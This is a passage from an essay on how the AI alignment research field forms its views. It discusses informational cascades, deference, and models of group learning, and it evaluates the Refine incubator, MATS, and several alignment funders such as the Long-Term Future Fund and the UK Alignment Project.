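Double counting can do more damage when people see only what others chose. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) call the result an informational cascade, in which a person does best to follow those ahead of her regardless of her own information. In one of their examples, a referee who knows that another journal has rejected a paper leans towards rejecting it too, and a third referee who knows about both rejections leans further.

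In their basic model, people decide in sequence whether to adopt something, and each sees all earlier choices but not the reasons for them. Each also has a private piece of evidence that points to the right choice, say, 70% of the time. The first person follows her evidence, so the second can infer from her choice what she saw. If his evidence agrees with hers, he makes the same choice, and if it conflicts, the two pieces cancel out and he tosses a coin.

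If the first two people make the same choice, the third copies them even if her own evidence favors the other option, because two matching choices outweigh it. Others therefore can't tell from her choice what she saw. The fourth person is in the same position she was, so he copies too, as does everyone after him.

A wrong cascade starts after two people in 19.5% of cases. In 9% both have misleading evidence (0.3 × 0.3). In another 10.5% only the first does, and the second loses the coin toss (0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5). A correct cascade starts in 59.5% of cases by the same reasoning. In the remaining 21% the two choices differ, and the third person starts afresh with the same odds as the first. The eventual share of wrong cascades is therefore

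0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595) = 24.7%.

The binomial distribution gives the corresponding figures for people who judge independently and then vote.

| Who decides | Chance of the wrong choice |
|---|---|
| One person alone | 30% |
| A queue of any great length, each seeing only earlier choices | 24.7% |
| A majority of 3 independent people | 21.6% |
| A majority of 9 independent people | 9.9% |
| A majority of 25 independent people | 1.7% |

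Three people who vote independently are more likely to be right than thousands who choose in turn after seeing earlier choices, even though each of the thousands reasons correctly and together they have more than enough evidence to find the right answer. Once a cascade starts, people's choices no longer reflect their own evidence, so that evidence stays private. A newcomer who sees a hundred researchers in a cascade should therefore be only 75% confident that they are right, the same as if she had seen two.

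The same weakness makes cascades easy to break. If one more piece of public evidence points against the accepted choice, confidence in that choice falls from 75% to 57%, and the next person again follows her own evidence. Bikhchandani and his co-authors use this fragility to explain sudden changes of fashion. In a research field, a single well-argued dissent can therefore matter a great deal, provided that the agreement was a cascade and did not rest on a large body of shared evidence.

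*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a later survey, compares this arrangement with one in which people see their predecessors' evidence as well as their choices. When people can see that evidence, the public evidence keeps growing and the group eventually settles on the right option. The remedy for a cascade is therefore to share more evidence. Someone who reports her independent impression tells her colleagues what her own evidence suggests, which her choice alone might have hidden.

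The bandit models behind the case for sparse networks don't cover cascades, because their simulated researchers share results and infer nothing from one another's choices. In a cascade, people can go wrong even when the evidence is good on the whole, because they see only one another's verdicts. So we can't use results about how many links a bandit network should have to decide whether newcomers should form their own view first.

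Alignment researchers publish arguments and experimental results, so the field as a whole is far from a pure cascade, but newcomers' choices are closer to one. Newcomers can see where respected people work long before they understand why, and they can see which topics attract jobs and grants. If they choose an agenda on that basis, the next group of newcomers will see even more people working on it.

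### Copying what seems to succeed

Perhaps a newcomer could avoid the problem by judging agendas by their results instead of their reputations, and joining the one that has done best so far. Louis and Dubova (2026), in *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, tested such a rule in 2,301 simulations of scientists building theories of an artificial world. Each theory is a small neural network that a scientist fits to the data from her experiments. Scientists exchange data and sometimes copy parts of each other's theories. They can judge a theory only by how well it fits data they have already collected, while Louis and Dubova can check it against the whole artificial world.

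The simulated scientists overestimated their theories whatever rule they used for copying, and they did so more when they preferred to copy the theories that seemed most successful. With that preference, they discarded poor theories efficiently but explored a narrower range of possibilities and missed better theories. More complex worlds made the problem worse. When the scientists adjusted their copying to maximise apparent success, the actual quality of their theories fell.

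This simulation resembles alignment research more closely than the bandit model does, because alignment researchers also judge agendas by proxies. It supports caution about following apparent success, but it only indirectly supports forming one's own view first. The simulated agents who are less guided by success still copy, at the extreme almost at random, and none of them reasons about why a theory might be wrong before copying it.

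### When good advice for one person is bad for the group

Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks use four formal criteria of rationality to prove their independence thesis for bandit problems. The thesis is that a learning method can be rational for an individual but not for a group in which everyone uses it, and vice versa. Deference is a natural example. A person who adopts her colleagues' average opinion will usually be more accurate than one who trusts herself, but if everyone did this there would be no independent opinions to average. Lewis raises this objection himself and accepts that a community of people who only deferred would stagnate.

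A reader's comment on Lewis's essay describes an unpublished simulation that quantifies the conflict. People take turns guessing a cow's weight. Each combines her own observation with the average of all earlier guesses, and everyone defers to that average to the same degree. Individual guesses were most accurate when the average counted for about 78% of each guess, but the more people deferred, the more slowly the crowd's average approached the cow's true weight. By the formula for the average, a crowd in which nobody defers has to become four times as large to halve its typical error. If the earlier average counts for 75% of each guess, the crowd eventually has to become about sixteen times as large. In the simulation, any one person could also improve her own guess by deferring completely, as long as the others deferred less than 78%.

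Reporting impressions separately removes much, but not all, of this conflict, because the group can then average the private observations regardless of what people end up believing. Suppose that 25 researchers choose between two agendas and each has an independent impression that is right 70% of the time. They report their impressions honestly and, as Aird recommends, act on the combined view. All 25 then work on the better agenda in 98.3% of cases. In the other 1.7%, nobody works on it, so nobody produces the evidence that would reveal the mistake. If each researcher acts on her own impression instead, both agendas will almost certainly have somebody working on them, but on average seven or eight people will work on the worse one.

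Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much researchers learn from the work itself. If they will never know more than they do now, they should all act on the combined view. If a year of work on each agenda would reveal which is better, it may be worth having seven or eight researchers misplaced to make sure that each agenda gets that work. Aird's norm therefore protects the group against cascades but not against lock-in, because preventing lock-in requires at least some people to act on minority views.

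A commenter on *Independent impressions* argues that people should let their own impressions guide their research and career choices, because they may work better on something whose value they can see for themselves. They should consider others' beliefs carefully, the commenter says, but not move far towards them if the arguments are unpersuasive. The commenter makes an exception when there is an incentive to defer, for example when someone can get a job on the fashionable topic but not on the one they think most useful. That exception would weaken the practice considerably in a field where a few employers and funders decide which jobs exist.

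Some alignment researchers defend inside views mainly because having them improves research, whether or not the views are true. A researcher makes many small decisions, and she needs a detailed model of why her problem matters to make them well. If she works on robustness because a senior colleague told her it was the most valuable topic, she may improve it in a way that has nothing to do with his reasons for valuing it. Suppose she has a 2% chance of doing something useful on that topic and a 20% chance on one she understands. The recommended topic would have to be more than ten times as valuable to be the better choice. This argument is weaker if the colleague can supervise her, because she can then use his model while she builds her own.

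### Firmly held views in the models

People who work out their own view may also hold on to it longer. In his 2010 paper, Zollman varied both the strength of his simulated researchers' initial beliefs and the network connecting them. Strong initial beliefs helped densely connected communities, because some researchers kept testing the less popular method even after everyone had heard about its unfavorable results. Strong beliefs hurt sparsely connected communities, where researchers received too little evidence to correct them and disagreement lasted too long.

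In the two-drug example from the first section, drug Y succeeds 60% of the time, and each success beyond the number of failures multiplies a doctor's odds that Y is better by 1.5. A sceptic who puts the probability that Y is better at one in a thousand needs to see 18 more successes than failures before she prescribes it, which takes about 90 trials on average. If nine colleagues each report ten trials of Y per round, she will typically have seen enough after one round. If only one colleague she hears from uses Y, it will take about nine rounds. If she is in a ring and neither of her neighbours uses Y, she may hear nothing that changes her mind until one of them switches.

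Strong views and fewer communication channels are therefore alternatives, and a field that encourages both may split into permanent camps. This is a reason to combine independent views with open communication. A funder who places stubborn people far from the main groups should also make sure they still see those groups' results.

In *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?*, Gabriel and O'Connor reach a similar conclusion in a different way. Their simulated researchers are more likely to ignore evidence that doesn't fit what they already believe. Mild bias often helped the group, because its members kept testing a method after results that would otherwise have put them off, but stronger bias hurt it. We can't tell from the model where mild bias ends and strong bias begins in a real community, and no one has measured whether forming an inside view makes alignment researchers more stubborn.

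### Two experiments on estimates

Experiments with people have tested more directly whether hearing others' judgements makes a group less accurate. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students factual questions and let them revise their answers over five rounds. Some saw the average of their group's answers, some saw every answer, and a control group saw neither. Seeing others' answers made the estimates more alike and people more confident, but it did not make the collective estimate more accurate. The truth also tended to end up nearer the edge of the range of answers, which would have misled an observer using that range to locate it.

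*Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) reports a larger experiment with a more favourable result. In networks where everyone had the same number of contacts, exchanging estimates made people's estimates more alike and the group's average more accurate. In centralised networks, where one person's estimate reached everyone else, the average was more likely to get worse.

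Both results can occur in a small example where the true value is 100 and four people guess 90, 100, 110 and 180, for an average of 120.

- If all four see the average and move halfway towards it, their guesses become 105, 110, 115 and 150. The average is still 120, but the truth now lies outside the range, as in the pattern Lorenz and colleagues describe.
- If the three accurate people stay where they are and only the fourth moves halfway, to 150, the average improves to 112.5. Becker and colleagues explain their result in this way: people with better estimates revised them less.
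- If the fourth person is at the centre of the network, the others see only his 180, while he sees their average of 100. When all of them move halfway towards what they see, the group's average rises to 140.

The two experiments' results therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. Both found that social influence reduces the diversity of estimates. Lorenz and colleagues consider this harmful because the collective estimate did not improve, whereas Becker and colleagues found that it did improve when no single person dominated and the most accurate people changed their estimates least.

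The second condition is doubtful in alignment research. People who guess a quantity may have some sense of how good their guess is, but a researcher who has never seen her agenda succeed or fail has much less evidence to judge by, and her confidence may reflect her temperament more than her accuracy. Newcomers who all look to the same few prominent researchers also resemble the centralised network more than the one in which influence helped. Recording the newcomers' views before those researchers speak would at least let the group compare first estimates with revised ones.

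### Shared introductions and old mistakes

The low error rate of 25 independent judges depends on their mistakes having separate causes. People who enter alignment often read the same introductory courses and essays, so they may make the same mistakes without ever discussing them. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the shared reading is sound, in which case each reader is right 80% of the time, and a 20% chance that it is misleading, in which case each is right only 30% of the time. Each reader is still right 70% of the time overall, but a majority of 25 is now wrong 19.7% of the time instead of 1.7%, even though no reader knows what the others think. Recruiting more readers would not help, because almost all the error comes from cases where the reading is misleading.

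The main weakness of the practice as a source of different starting points is that advice to think for oneself changes how people use an introduction but not which one they read. The usual method of interviewing researchers and reconstructing their arguments may even make newcomers more alike if they all interview the same people. A programme can instead select people with different backgrounds, as Refine, an incubator for unorthodox agendas, aimed to do. Experimenters can also assign different first directions to language models that do research.

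Not knowing the literature also causes problems. Lewis complains of would-be iconoclasts who have a shaky grasp of the basics and repeat points that specialists have already discussed better. When he thinks he has found something new outside his own field, he first searches the literature and then asks experts. Newcomers to alignment could do the same after writing down their own view. They would still lose some time on ideas that others have already refuted, but not the years they might lose if they never checked.

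Writing the view down matters because people find it hard to reconstruct what they thought before they heard the experts. A dated page listing the newcomer's main claims, and which of them she took from somebody else, would let a supervisor see whether her disagreement comes from a new argument or a known mistake. Comparing these pages across a group would also show how much of its apparent independence is real. If ten newcomers all took the same crucial claim from the same essay, their agreement on it should count for little more than the essay itself.

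Not everyone has to form a view before reading the consensus. In the cascade model, a person who follows the majority of nine independent judges is wrong in about 10% of cases, compared with 25% in an ordinary queue. A field could therefore get much of the benefit if a modest number of people formed and published their own views before the rest chose what to work on. Those people would need to have read different things, and the rest would need to be able to tell which of the published views were formed independently and which were adopted from others.

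## Refine, an incubator for unorthodox agendas

Newcomers who think for themselves may still end up alike if they have read the same things, so a programme can try to recruit people who already think differently. Refine tried this in 2022. Adam Shimi ran it at Conjecture, an AI alignment company with offices in London, with funding from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to individuals and small projects. Shimi wanted researchers with "their own radically different agendas", he wrote in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), and after the first cohort finished he counted how many he had got.

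### Inherited assumptions

Shimi explained his reasons for the programme in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022). He thought no existing approach would solve alignment by itself, and that hard scientific questions are usually solved with evidence from many angles. He focused on conceptual research, which proposes solutions or clarifies basic ideas, because he thought it produces most new ways of seeing the problem.

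Shimi's main complaint was about mentorship. Newcomers mostly learned conceptual research from people already doing it, and along with skills they picked up what he calls ontological commitments, which are assumptions about what the problem consists of. If a mentor always describes an advanced AI as an agent pursuing a goal, his student will look for the right goal to give it, and may never ask whether the description fits, even if she rejects most of his answers.

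Newcomers who avoided mentors, however, got feedback from hardly anyone. Shimi also thought false beliefs about the entry requirements put people off. Many believed they had to know all the earlier literature, master mathematics and philosophy, or have a background in machine learning.

Shimi offered no data on how strongly mentors shape their students, but his *Shapes of Mind and Pluralism in Alignment* (2022) describes how researchers come to differ. It contrasts John Wentworth, who approaches alignment like a statistical physicist, with Paul Christiano, who approaches it like a theoretical computer scientist. Shimi traces such habits to people's education, what they know deeply and their lives outside research. If he is right, most of what makes a researcher different is already in place when she applies to a programme, and recruitment matters more than anything in the three months that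 follow.

### Twelve weeks with a generalist mentor

Refine followed the model of startup incubators such as Y Combinator. Shimi looked first for resourcefulness and persistence, then for access to "weird and different ideas", and then for an understanding of alignment. He chose Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. Four came from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. Two knew the field well, two had thought about alignment a great deal on their own, and one was fairly new to it. They received a stipend, travel and housing, and worked together in person, first in France and then in London.

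Shimi mentored the participants himself. He wanted the mentor to be a generalist who could see merits and faults in almost any approach, rather than a specialist supervising work on his own topic. The first week covered the history and philosophy of science, and the second covered the epistemology of alignment, meaning how anyone could know that a solution works.

For the remaining ten weeks, participants developed ideas in a loop. A participant proposed an idea, and discussion brought out its assumptions, its limits and what could be learned from it even if it was wrong. If the idea was irrelevant or had no clear next step, she wrote up what she had learned and started on another. Otherwise she went on to the questions the discussion had raised.

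This is a sensible way to search a rugged landscape, because starting again lets a researcher leave a mediocre peak. In the row of nine solutions from the first section, a searcher who always moves to the better neighbour ends at the payoff of 6 if she starts on any of the first five, and at 9 if she starts on any of the last four. She has a 44% chance of finding the 9 with one random start and a 69% chance with two. But if she only considers starting from the first five, she never finds it, however many times she restarts. The loop therefore needed people who would begin in different places.

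Before the programme began, however, participants read and discussed posts by the established alignment researchers Andrew Critch, Wentworth, Evan Hubinger, Christiano and Nate Soares. These posts present different views of the problem, but the programme introduced everyone to the same five views before asking for new ones. Wentworth and Hubinger, along with three other outside researchers (Steve Byrnes, Vanessa Kosoy and Ramana Kumar), also agreed to look at the work of at least some participants and say whether it excited them. A participant who hoped for a grant or a job afterwards had some reason to produce work that these people would recognise as relevant.

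### Zero out of five

In November 2022, a few weeks after the programme ended, Shimi scored the result as 0 out of 5 against his own target. Without saying which participants he meant, he reported that two were pursuing their own research bets, but that these were not radically different from established approaches. A third was still developing one. Another had found a neglected opportunity in field-building (bringing people and resources into the field), and the last wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly.

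Shimi was pleased with much else. Participants wrote about 25 posts for the Alignment Forum, met many researchers and became more productive. In an exit survey, all of them said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had done more for them than what they would otherwise have been doing. Several alignment researchers told Shimi that the participants had a deep understanding of the problem, although he acknowledges that some had worked in alignment before and that he also received negative feedback. Conjecture's post-mortem does not include the five evaluators' individual assessments, which would have been the best outside evidence of the research's quality.

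The number of posts is weak evidence of new agendas. LessWrong's *Refine*, a list of posts about the programme, includes 19 by participants, of which Bricman wrote eight and Chin seven. Chin's include a newcomer's guide to the field and a summary of an existing course. These may well have helped readers, but a researcher can write both without an agenda of her own.

Shimi blamed a lack of optimisation, starting with where he had recruited. He had advertised on the websites and chat groups of the effective altruism and rationalist communities, where many alignment researchers already spent time. The applicants were alike in many ways, and he saw no chance of ending up with a linguist or a sociologist.

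He also thought he should have selected harder for people who wanted to start conceptual work immediately, could handle the stress of working independently, had their own ideas and could learn from mistakes. Most participants did well on these traits, but each needed to improve on at least one. Stricter selection might have produced more independent researchers, but it is less clear that it would have produced more unusual ones, since someone can have all four traits and still hold the usual views about alignment.

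His last explanation was the programme's content. Participants had mostly discussed two of Shimi's themes and received feedback on their ideas. He now thought they should have started with exercises on how their research would lead to a solution, trying hard to find holes in models of alignment, and a broad survey of existing work. Mentors would then have spent less effort translating participants' ideas into something relevant.

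This remedy conflicts with the first one. A sociologist would be valuable because she doesn't yet see the problem as alignment researchers do, and an early tour of their work would teach her to see it their way. Writing down her own view first would help, but Shimi describes the tour as a necessary first step.

### Which independence Refine created

Refine aimed at one of the four kinds of independence, different starting points, and achieved it only to a small degree. It didn't reduce or delay contact with the field, since participants read the field's posts beforehand and talked to many of its researchers during the programme. Nobody assigned them directions either. Refine did change the mentoring, but the gain from that is uncertain. A generalist mentor may impose fewer assumptions on each person than a specialist would, but all five participants had the same one, and much of the discussion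 was about his ideas. Five apprentices with five different mentors might have disagreed more.

More isolation would have had a drawback too. In *Refine: what helped me write more?* (2022), Gietelink Oldenziel lists contact with people who were keen to read his work among the things that helped him write. He noticed a big difference between Conjecture's office, where many people cared about alignment, and his home, where he was the only one. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that a programme for unorthodox researchers should give them company even if it shields them from the consensus.

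### Apprentices and outsiders

Refine contrasted most with MATS, the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, which matches each scholar with an experienced researcher. Shimi called this an accelerated PhD. In his view, MATS looked for people who thought somewhat like its mentors, whereas Refine looked for people who thought unlike anyone in the field. PIBBSS, a programme that brings researchers from other disciplines into alignment, fell in between because it started from the kinds of outsider that current alignment researchers expected to find useful. Shimi said PIBBSS had gathered a more diverse cohort than Refine but also had trouble with distant fields such as the social sciences.

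The MATS organisers answered a similar worry about deference in *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns* (2023). They tell scholars to "download but don't defer", meaning to learn a mentor's model thoroughly without adopting it on authority. One month into the in-person phase, scholars submit a plan stating which threat their project addresses and how it would help. The organisers invite speakers who disagree with each other and mix scholars from different mentors' groups in housing and discussion groups. Several scholars changed mentors when their interests diverged.

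These measures address the assumptions a scholar notices, but Shimi was worried about unnoticed ones, which peers can expose only if their own assumptions differ. The organisers say that their scholars generally come from AI safety and effective altruism communities, and they require everyone to know the material of an introductory AI safety course. The median scholar was a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics. MATS and Refine thus drew on much the same people and differed mainly in how they guided them.

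MATS still has the advantage of many mentors, which Shimi's criticism doesn't account for. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report that 63 scholars worked with 20 mentors in the winter of 2023–24. Even if every scholar had copied their mentor's view, the cohort could have held 20 different views. That variety helps a field compare the agendas it already has, but it does little if nobody has proposed the right one yet, which is the case Refine was meant for.

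Shimi planned no second cohort partly because these other programmes now existed. Most of them were new or did not exist when he conceived Refine. He had also come to doubt the aim of producing new researchers with new agendas, which he argued leaves the hard question of what would solve alignment to the next generation. That might be right if there were plenty of time, or if he had no ideas himself. But he had a plan for his own team at Conjecture and thought he was a worse field-builder than most of those he knew. These are good reasons for Shimi to stop, but they don't show that the field has enough agendas. He still thought MATS was unlikely to fill the gap in reaching people with very different profiles.

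No later cohort appears on the AI Alignment Forum's *Refine* page, which in November 2025 described the incubator in the past tense.

### After the programme

Within about half a year, Leake founded Orthogonal, a research organisation she announced in spring 2023. It works on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they pursue goals. Its main agenda, QACI, is an attempt to write down a formal goal that would lead to good outcomes if an AI pursued it. Orthogonal planned to pair this with an AI that takes such a goal as its input. *Formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, by Leake and Persson, later set out the mathematics in detail.

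Whether this would have raised Shimi's score is a matter of judgement. QACI is a distinct proposal with its own organisation, which is more than can be expected of most three-month programmes. But it was based on an established view of the problem. Leake wrote that Orthogonal largely shared the model of AI risk held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field.

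Gietelink Oldenziel went mostly into building institutions. His posts from 2024 to 2026 include announcements of three ILIAD conferences on the mathematics of alignment, a planned alignment journal and several training programmes. One of these programmes began as a residency run jointly with PIBBSS. PIBBSS's *Research Residency 2026* aimed for residents to obtain funding to start new research groups or support other projects, which is easier to check than radical difference. The residency then developed into a taught course and a three-month fellowship, according to Iliad's *Announcing: Iliad Intensive + Iliad Fellowship* (2026). Iliad selects applicants for its autumn 2026 programmes by estimated mathematical strength. The fellowship is mentored, so Gietelink Oldenziel, who took part in Refine, now helps to promote training that relies on the kind of mentorship Refine was designed to avoid.

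Apprenticeship need not make the field more uniform. In October 2026 Gietelink Oldenziel compared Simplex and Timaeus, two organisations that study the basic science of AI systems. Each bases its agenda on a senior scientist's mathematical framework, Simplex on James Crutchfield's and Timaeus on Sumio Watanabe's. Both groups inherited their assumptions, but from different people whose frameworks came from outside alignment. Shimi's argument therefore applies most strongly when all the mentors belong to one field. A programme could give its apprentices different starting points by finding mentors outside alignment.

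### What one cohort can show

Zero successes among five people are evidence only against a high success rate. If a programme like Refine gave each participant a 50% chance of developing a radically different agenda, all five would fail only 3% of the time, so we can be fairly confident that its success rate was lower than that. With a 20% chance each, all five would fail 33% of the time, and with a 10% chance, 59% of the time. Yet a funder might be very happy with one good new agenda for every ten participants. At that rate, Shimi would have needed 29 participants, or about six cohorts, for a 95% chance of at least one success.

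A funder who drops the idea because of this result is like Zollman's four researchers, who abandoned the better treatment after one unlucky round. Nobody will learn more about incubators for unorthodox agendas unless someone runs another. Some later programmes come close. AFFINE, for example, held a retreat in 2026 where participants tutored one another and looked for new ways to frame the alignment problem. But Refine's result is weak evidence about such a retreat, because the teaching and the aim are different.

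Refine also had no comparison group. When a reader asked for statistics on MATS or similar programmes, Shimi knew of none. Without such data, we can't tell whether five similar people would have done better or worse with specialist mentors, or with the same money and no programme. The result also doesn't refute his claim about mentorship, because participants could have absorbed the field's assumptions from its websites and posts before they met him, too early for a change of mentor to prevent it.

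A second attempt could test the claim more directly at modest cost. The organisers would recruit through university departments and professional societies outside the field, and ask each applicant to write a dated description of the alignment problem before reading about it. They would then randomly assign half of those accepted to specialist mentors and half to generalists. After a year, judges who did not know who had which kind of mentor could compare each person's agenda with their first description and with the field's existing agendas. If recruits began with unusual descriptions and ended with familiar agendas under both kinds of mentor, the problem would lie in contact with the field, and changing the mentors would not solve it.

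## Funding researchers outside the main groups

A funder can also pay people who already have an idea that no laboratory or large group has taken up, without recruiting or teaching them. The kind of independence that results depends on whom the funder picks and what the grant requires. The Long-Term Future Fund, which paid for Refine, also gave small grants directly to individuals. The Alignment Project, a newer fund run by the British government, gives much larger sums, mostly to people who already have a research post.

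### Grants to individuals

EA Funds, which housed the Long-Term Future Fund, reports more than 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million, or a little over $40,000 per grant on average. Most of the fund's managers did research or ran organisations themselves and made grants part time.

*Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (Bergal, Zhang, Habryka and colleagues, 2023) describes grants from January 2022 to April 2023 and explains some of the fund's decisions. One of the largest grants to an individual was $220,000 for Alexander Turner to spend a year on shard theory (an account of how training shapes an AI's values) and on the inner workings of systems trained by reward. The fund had previously given him $30,000 in 2020, $30,000 in 2021 and $31,500 in 2022, and had given $115,411 to a team he led.

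Oliver Habryka, who evaluated these grants, disagreed strongly with most of the directions Turner had chosen. He still considered the grants among the best the fund had made in recent years, because Turner had produced more insight than Habryka expected from an approach he considered fruitless. Habryka was more interested in rewarding work that showed he had been partly wrong about a direction than work whose effects he could predict. This is sound reasoning for a bandit problem, because a trial is most useful when its result could change what people do next.

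Habryka had less evidence to judge by in the case of Vanessa Kosoy, who received $100,000 towards two years of work on a mathematical agenda based on learning theory. He had read little of it and had found nobody who could explain it to him in a straightforward way. The grant helped to keep an unusual agenda going, but he based it on her reputation, relying on good references and what she had contributed to other discussions.

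Habryka explicitly cited diversity as a reason for a much smaller grant, $22,000 for meetups of readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten. He wanted more kinds of communities to work on problems he thought important. But in the discussion below the report, one manager wrote that almost all of the fund's grantees were "enmeshed" with the effective altruism community and its neighbours, and that this social group influenced them. The fund also gave $316,000 to the mentorship programme MATS, then called SERI MATS, and many of its scholars later received grants for independent projects. A researcher with no employer may therefore have learned about the problem from a mentor in one of the main groups.

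In 2026 the managers closed the fund. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* gives several reasons, including that the managers had other work they thought more valuable. Grants to individuals were also legally awkward for the parent charity, so the post's author had begun to limit what he would consider. EA Funds replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which starts with about $1 million and will typically make grants of less than $150,000. The new fund accepts applications from anyone, partly because EA Funds expects open calls to turn up "projects nobody thought to ask for". That comes close to asking for diverse approaches, although the fund's main purpose is to get more organisations started.

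### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants refine their plans and budgets before expert reviewers assessed the full proposals. Sixty projects, about one in thirteen applications, won grants. By then new partners had brought the fund to £27 million, or roughly £450,000 per project, more than ten times the Long-Term Future Fund's average grant.

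UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* calls for "a diversity of tools and perspectives" and sorts its open questions by academic discipline, so that mathematicians or psychologists can quickly find the questions in their own field. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris won a grant to study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose outcomes should follow a known probability distribution.

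These people bring tools that few alignment researchers have, but not necessarily a different view of the problem, because UK AISI has already stated it: how to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they try, and how to design systems that don't try. Applicants may propose work outside the listed questions, but the work has to fit one of these two aims. The project thus combines different starting points with a mild form of assigned directions.

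OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that today's dominant methods may not scale as the company expects, and that if they don't, outside groups doing "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated work" become especially important. Of the funders here, OpenAI comes closest to the argument from the network models. It also says that its money does not influence which projects UK AISI selects. This matters because a company that picked the projects could easily prefer work that complements its own.

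Other funders mean something else by diversity, or don't mention it among their aims. The AI Safety Fund has over $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the fund's aims as expanding the field, reducing risks and enabling independent evaluations. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* recommends $34.33 million in grants, some of which depend on the recipient raising money elsewhere. These conditions are meant to diversify an organisation's donors, which protects it if one leaves but doesn't change its research. The Foresight Institute accepts individual applicants, but its *Secure AI Grant* rules out proposals beyond four focus areas.

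The Alignment Project's rules also make its funding hard to use for someone who works alone, so "independent" here mostly means outside the AI companies. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a lead applicant needs an employment contract with a host organisation for the whole grant, which excludes most doctoral students. Independent researchers may apply, but a sponsoring organisation usually has to receive the money for them. UK AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, doesn't cover training, and is less likely to approve people who can't show they have delivered relevant work before.

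UK AISI expected to open another round that summer when it announced the first grants. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute plans other academic grants.

### What working alone is like

The main attraction of funding outside researchers is that they are free from an employer's agenda. Turner, for example, kept receiving grants even though he kept choosing directions his evaluator disliked. An employee whose manager disagreed that strongly would probably have had to change topic.

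The money is less dependable than a salary. The Long-Term Future Fund offered new grantees roughly 70% of what they could earn in industry. Habryka wanted the rate to be high enough to keep some talented people from going to companies, and low enough to deter those who mainly wanted a grant to avoid close supervision. At the end of 2022 donations fell and the managers raised their standard. By their own ratings, 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year would no longer have passed. In mid-2023 they put on hold about 40% of the grants that did pass. The median response time had been 29 days, but one applicant commented that he had applied in late April, written twice over the next four months and heard nothing.

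Short grants can also undo the freedom they are supposed to give. A researcher who must apply again in a year has reason to choose work that will look good to an evaluator by then. If her agenda needs three years to produce results, she may drop it or describe it as something more familiar.

Working alone also limits feedback. Researchers can find it harder to write alone, as Gietelink Oldenziel did at home, but Kosoy's case suggests a more serious problem. If a professional evaluator can't get anyone to explain an agenda to him, few people could find a mistake in it. A lone researcher may give up a good idea after a few bad results, or carry on for years with a bad one that a colleague would have quickly refuted.

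When a reader asked in 2023 what share of people funded to learn new skills were doing useful work several years later, the managers had no public figures. Their informal checks suggested that the grants were often useful, and they were planning evaluations with outside groups. The applicants whose grants they put on hold that year would make a good comparison group, since the managers had judged them worth funding. If those who never got the money did as well as those who did, perhaps inside a university or a company, the grants would have made little difference.

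### Why researchers leave exploration to each other

There is a case for paying outsiders even if they are no more talented or original than anyone else. In *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature*, Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016) question the assumption that science works best when scientists are left to themselves. When a researcher in their model tests the option she thinks is worse, everyone learns from it, but she alone gives up the better results she expected from her favourite. Each researcher would rather someone else did it, so the group explores less than would be best for all of them.

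Suppose that ten researchers work on agenda A, and there is a 25% chance that the neglected agenda B is in fact better. Anyone who spends a year on B loses 3 points of credit that she would have earned on A. If B is better, her year reveals it with a probability of 80%, and all ten then gain 5 points each by switching. The test is therefore worth

0.25 × 0.8 × 5 = 1 point

to each of them. The person who runs it pays 3 points to gain 1, so nobody does, although the group as a whole would come out 7 points ahead. A funder can solve this by paying one researcher slightly more than 2 points. Paying a second one would be a waste, because she would raise the chance of discovering B's merits only from 20% to 24%. That is worth 2 points to the ten researchers together and costs 3.

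The problem persists even when researchers lose little by exploring. If a year on B meant losing only half a point, each researcher would do it if she had to, but she would still prefer to wait for a colleague to do it.

People in experiments do seem to wait for each other's findings. In *Bandits in the lab*, Hoelzemann and Klein (2021) had participants experiment to learn about a situation they all shared, so each person's findings were useful to everyone. Participants' behaviour was consistent with strategic free-riding. But there were also "lonely pioneers", and participants switched back and forth more than the socially best equilibrium predicts.

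Alignment may have more pioneers than most fields, because many people enter it to reduce a danger to everyone. In the example, a researcher who values each colleague's gain at a quarter of her own would already choose B. She would still need funding for her living expenses, and if all ten researchers shared her values, they would have to agree on who should choose B.

Large laboratories may not need encouragement to explore. *Exploit or Explore?*, a study of how a group of large scientific labs divided their resources, estimates that they explored extensively. This is compatible with the model, since a director who funds many projects keeps the benefit of what each one reveals. The shortage of exploration should be worst among individuals and small teams. Its size is uncertain because Rosenstock and colleagues show that Kummerfeld and Zollman's results, like Zollman's own, are sensitive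 to the values chosen for the simulation.

### Ten researchers and two agendas

Even without free-riding, researchers may crowd into one agenda because they agree that it is the most promising. Suppose that exactly one of two agendas, A and B, can work, and everyone gives A a 60% chance. Each researcher on the right agenda has a 20% chance of solving the problem, independently of the others. With n people on the right agenda, the chance that somebody solves it is 1 − 0.8^n. Returns diminish quickly, with the first person adding 20 percentage points and the tenth adding fewer than 3.

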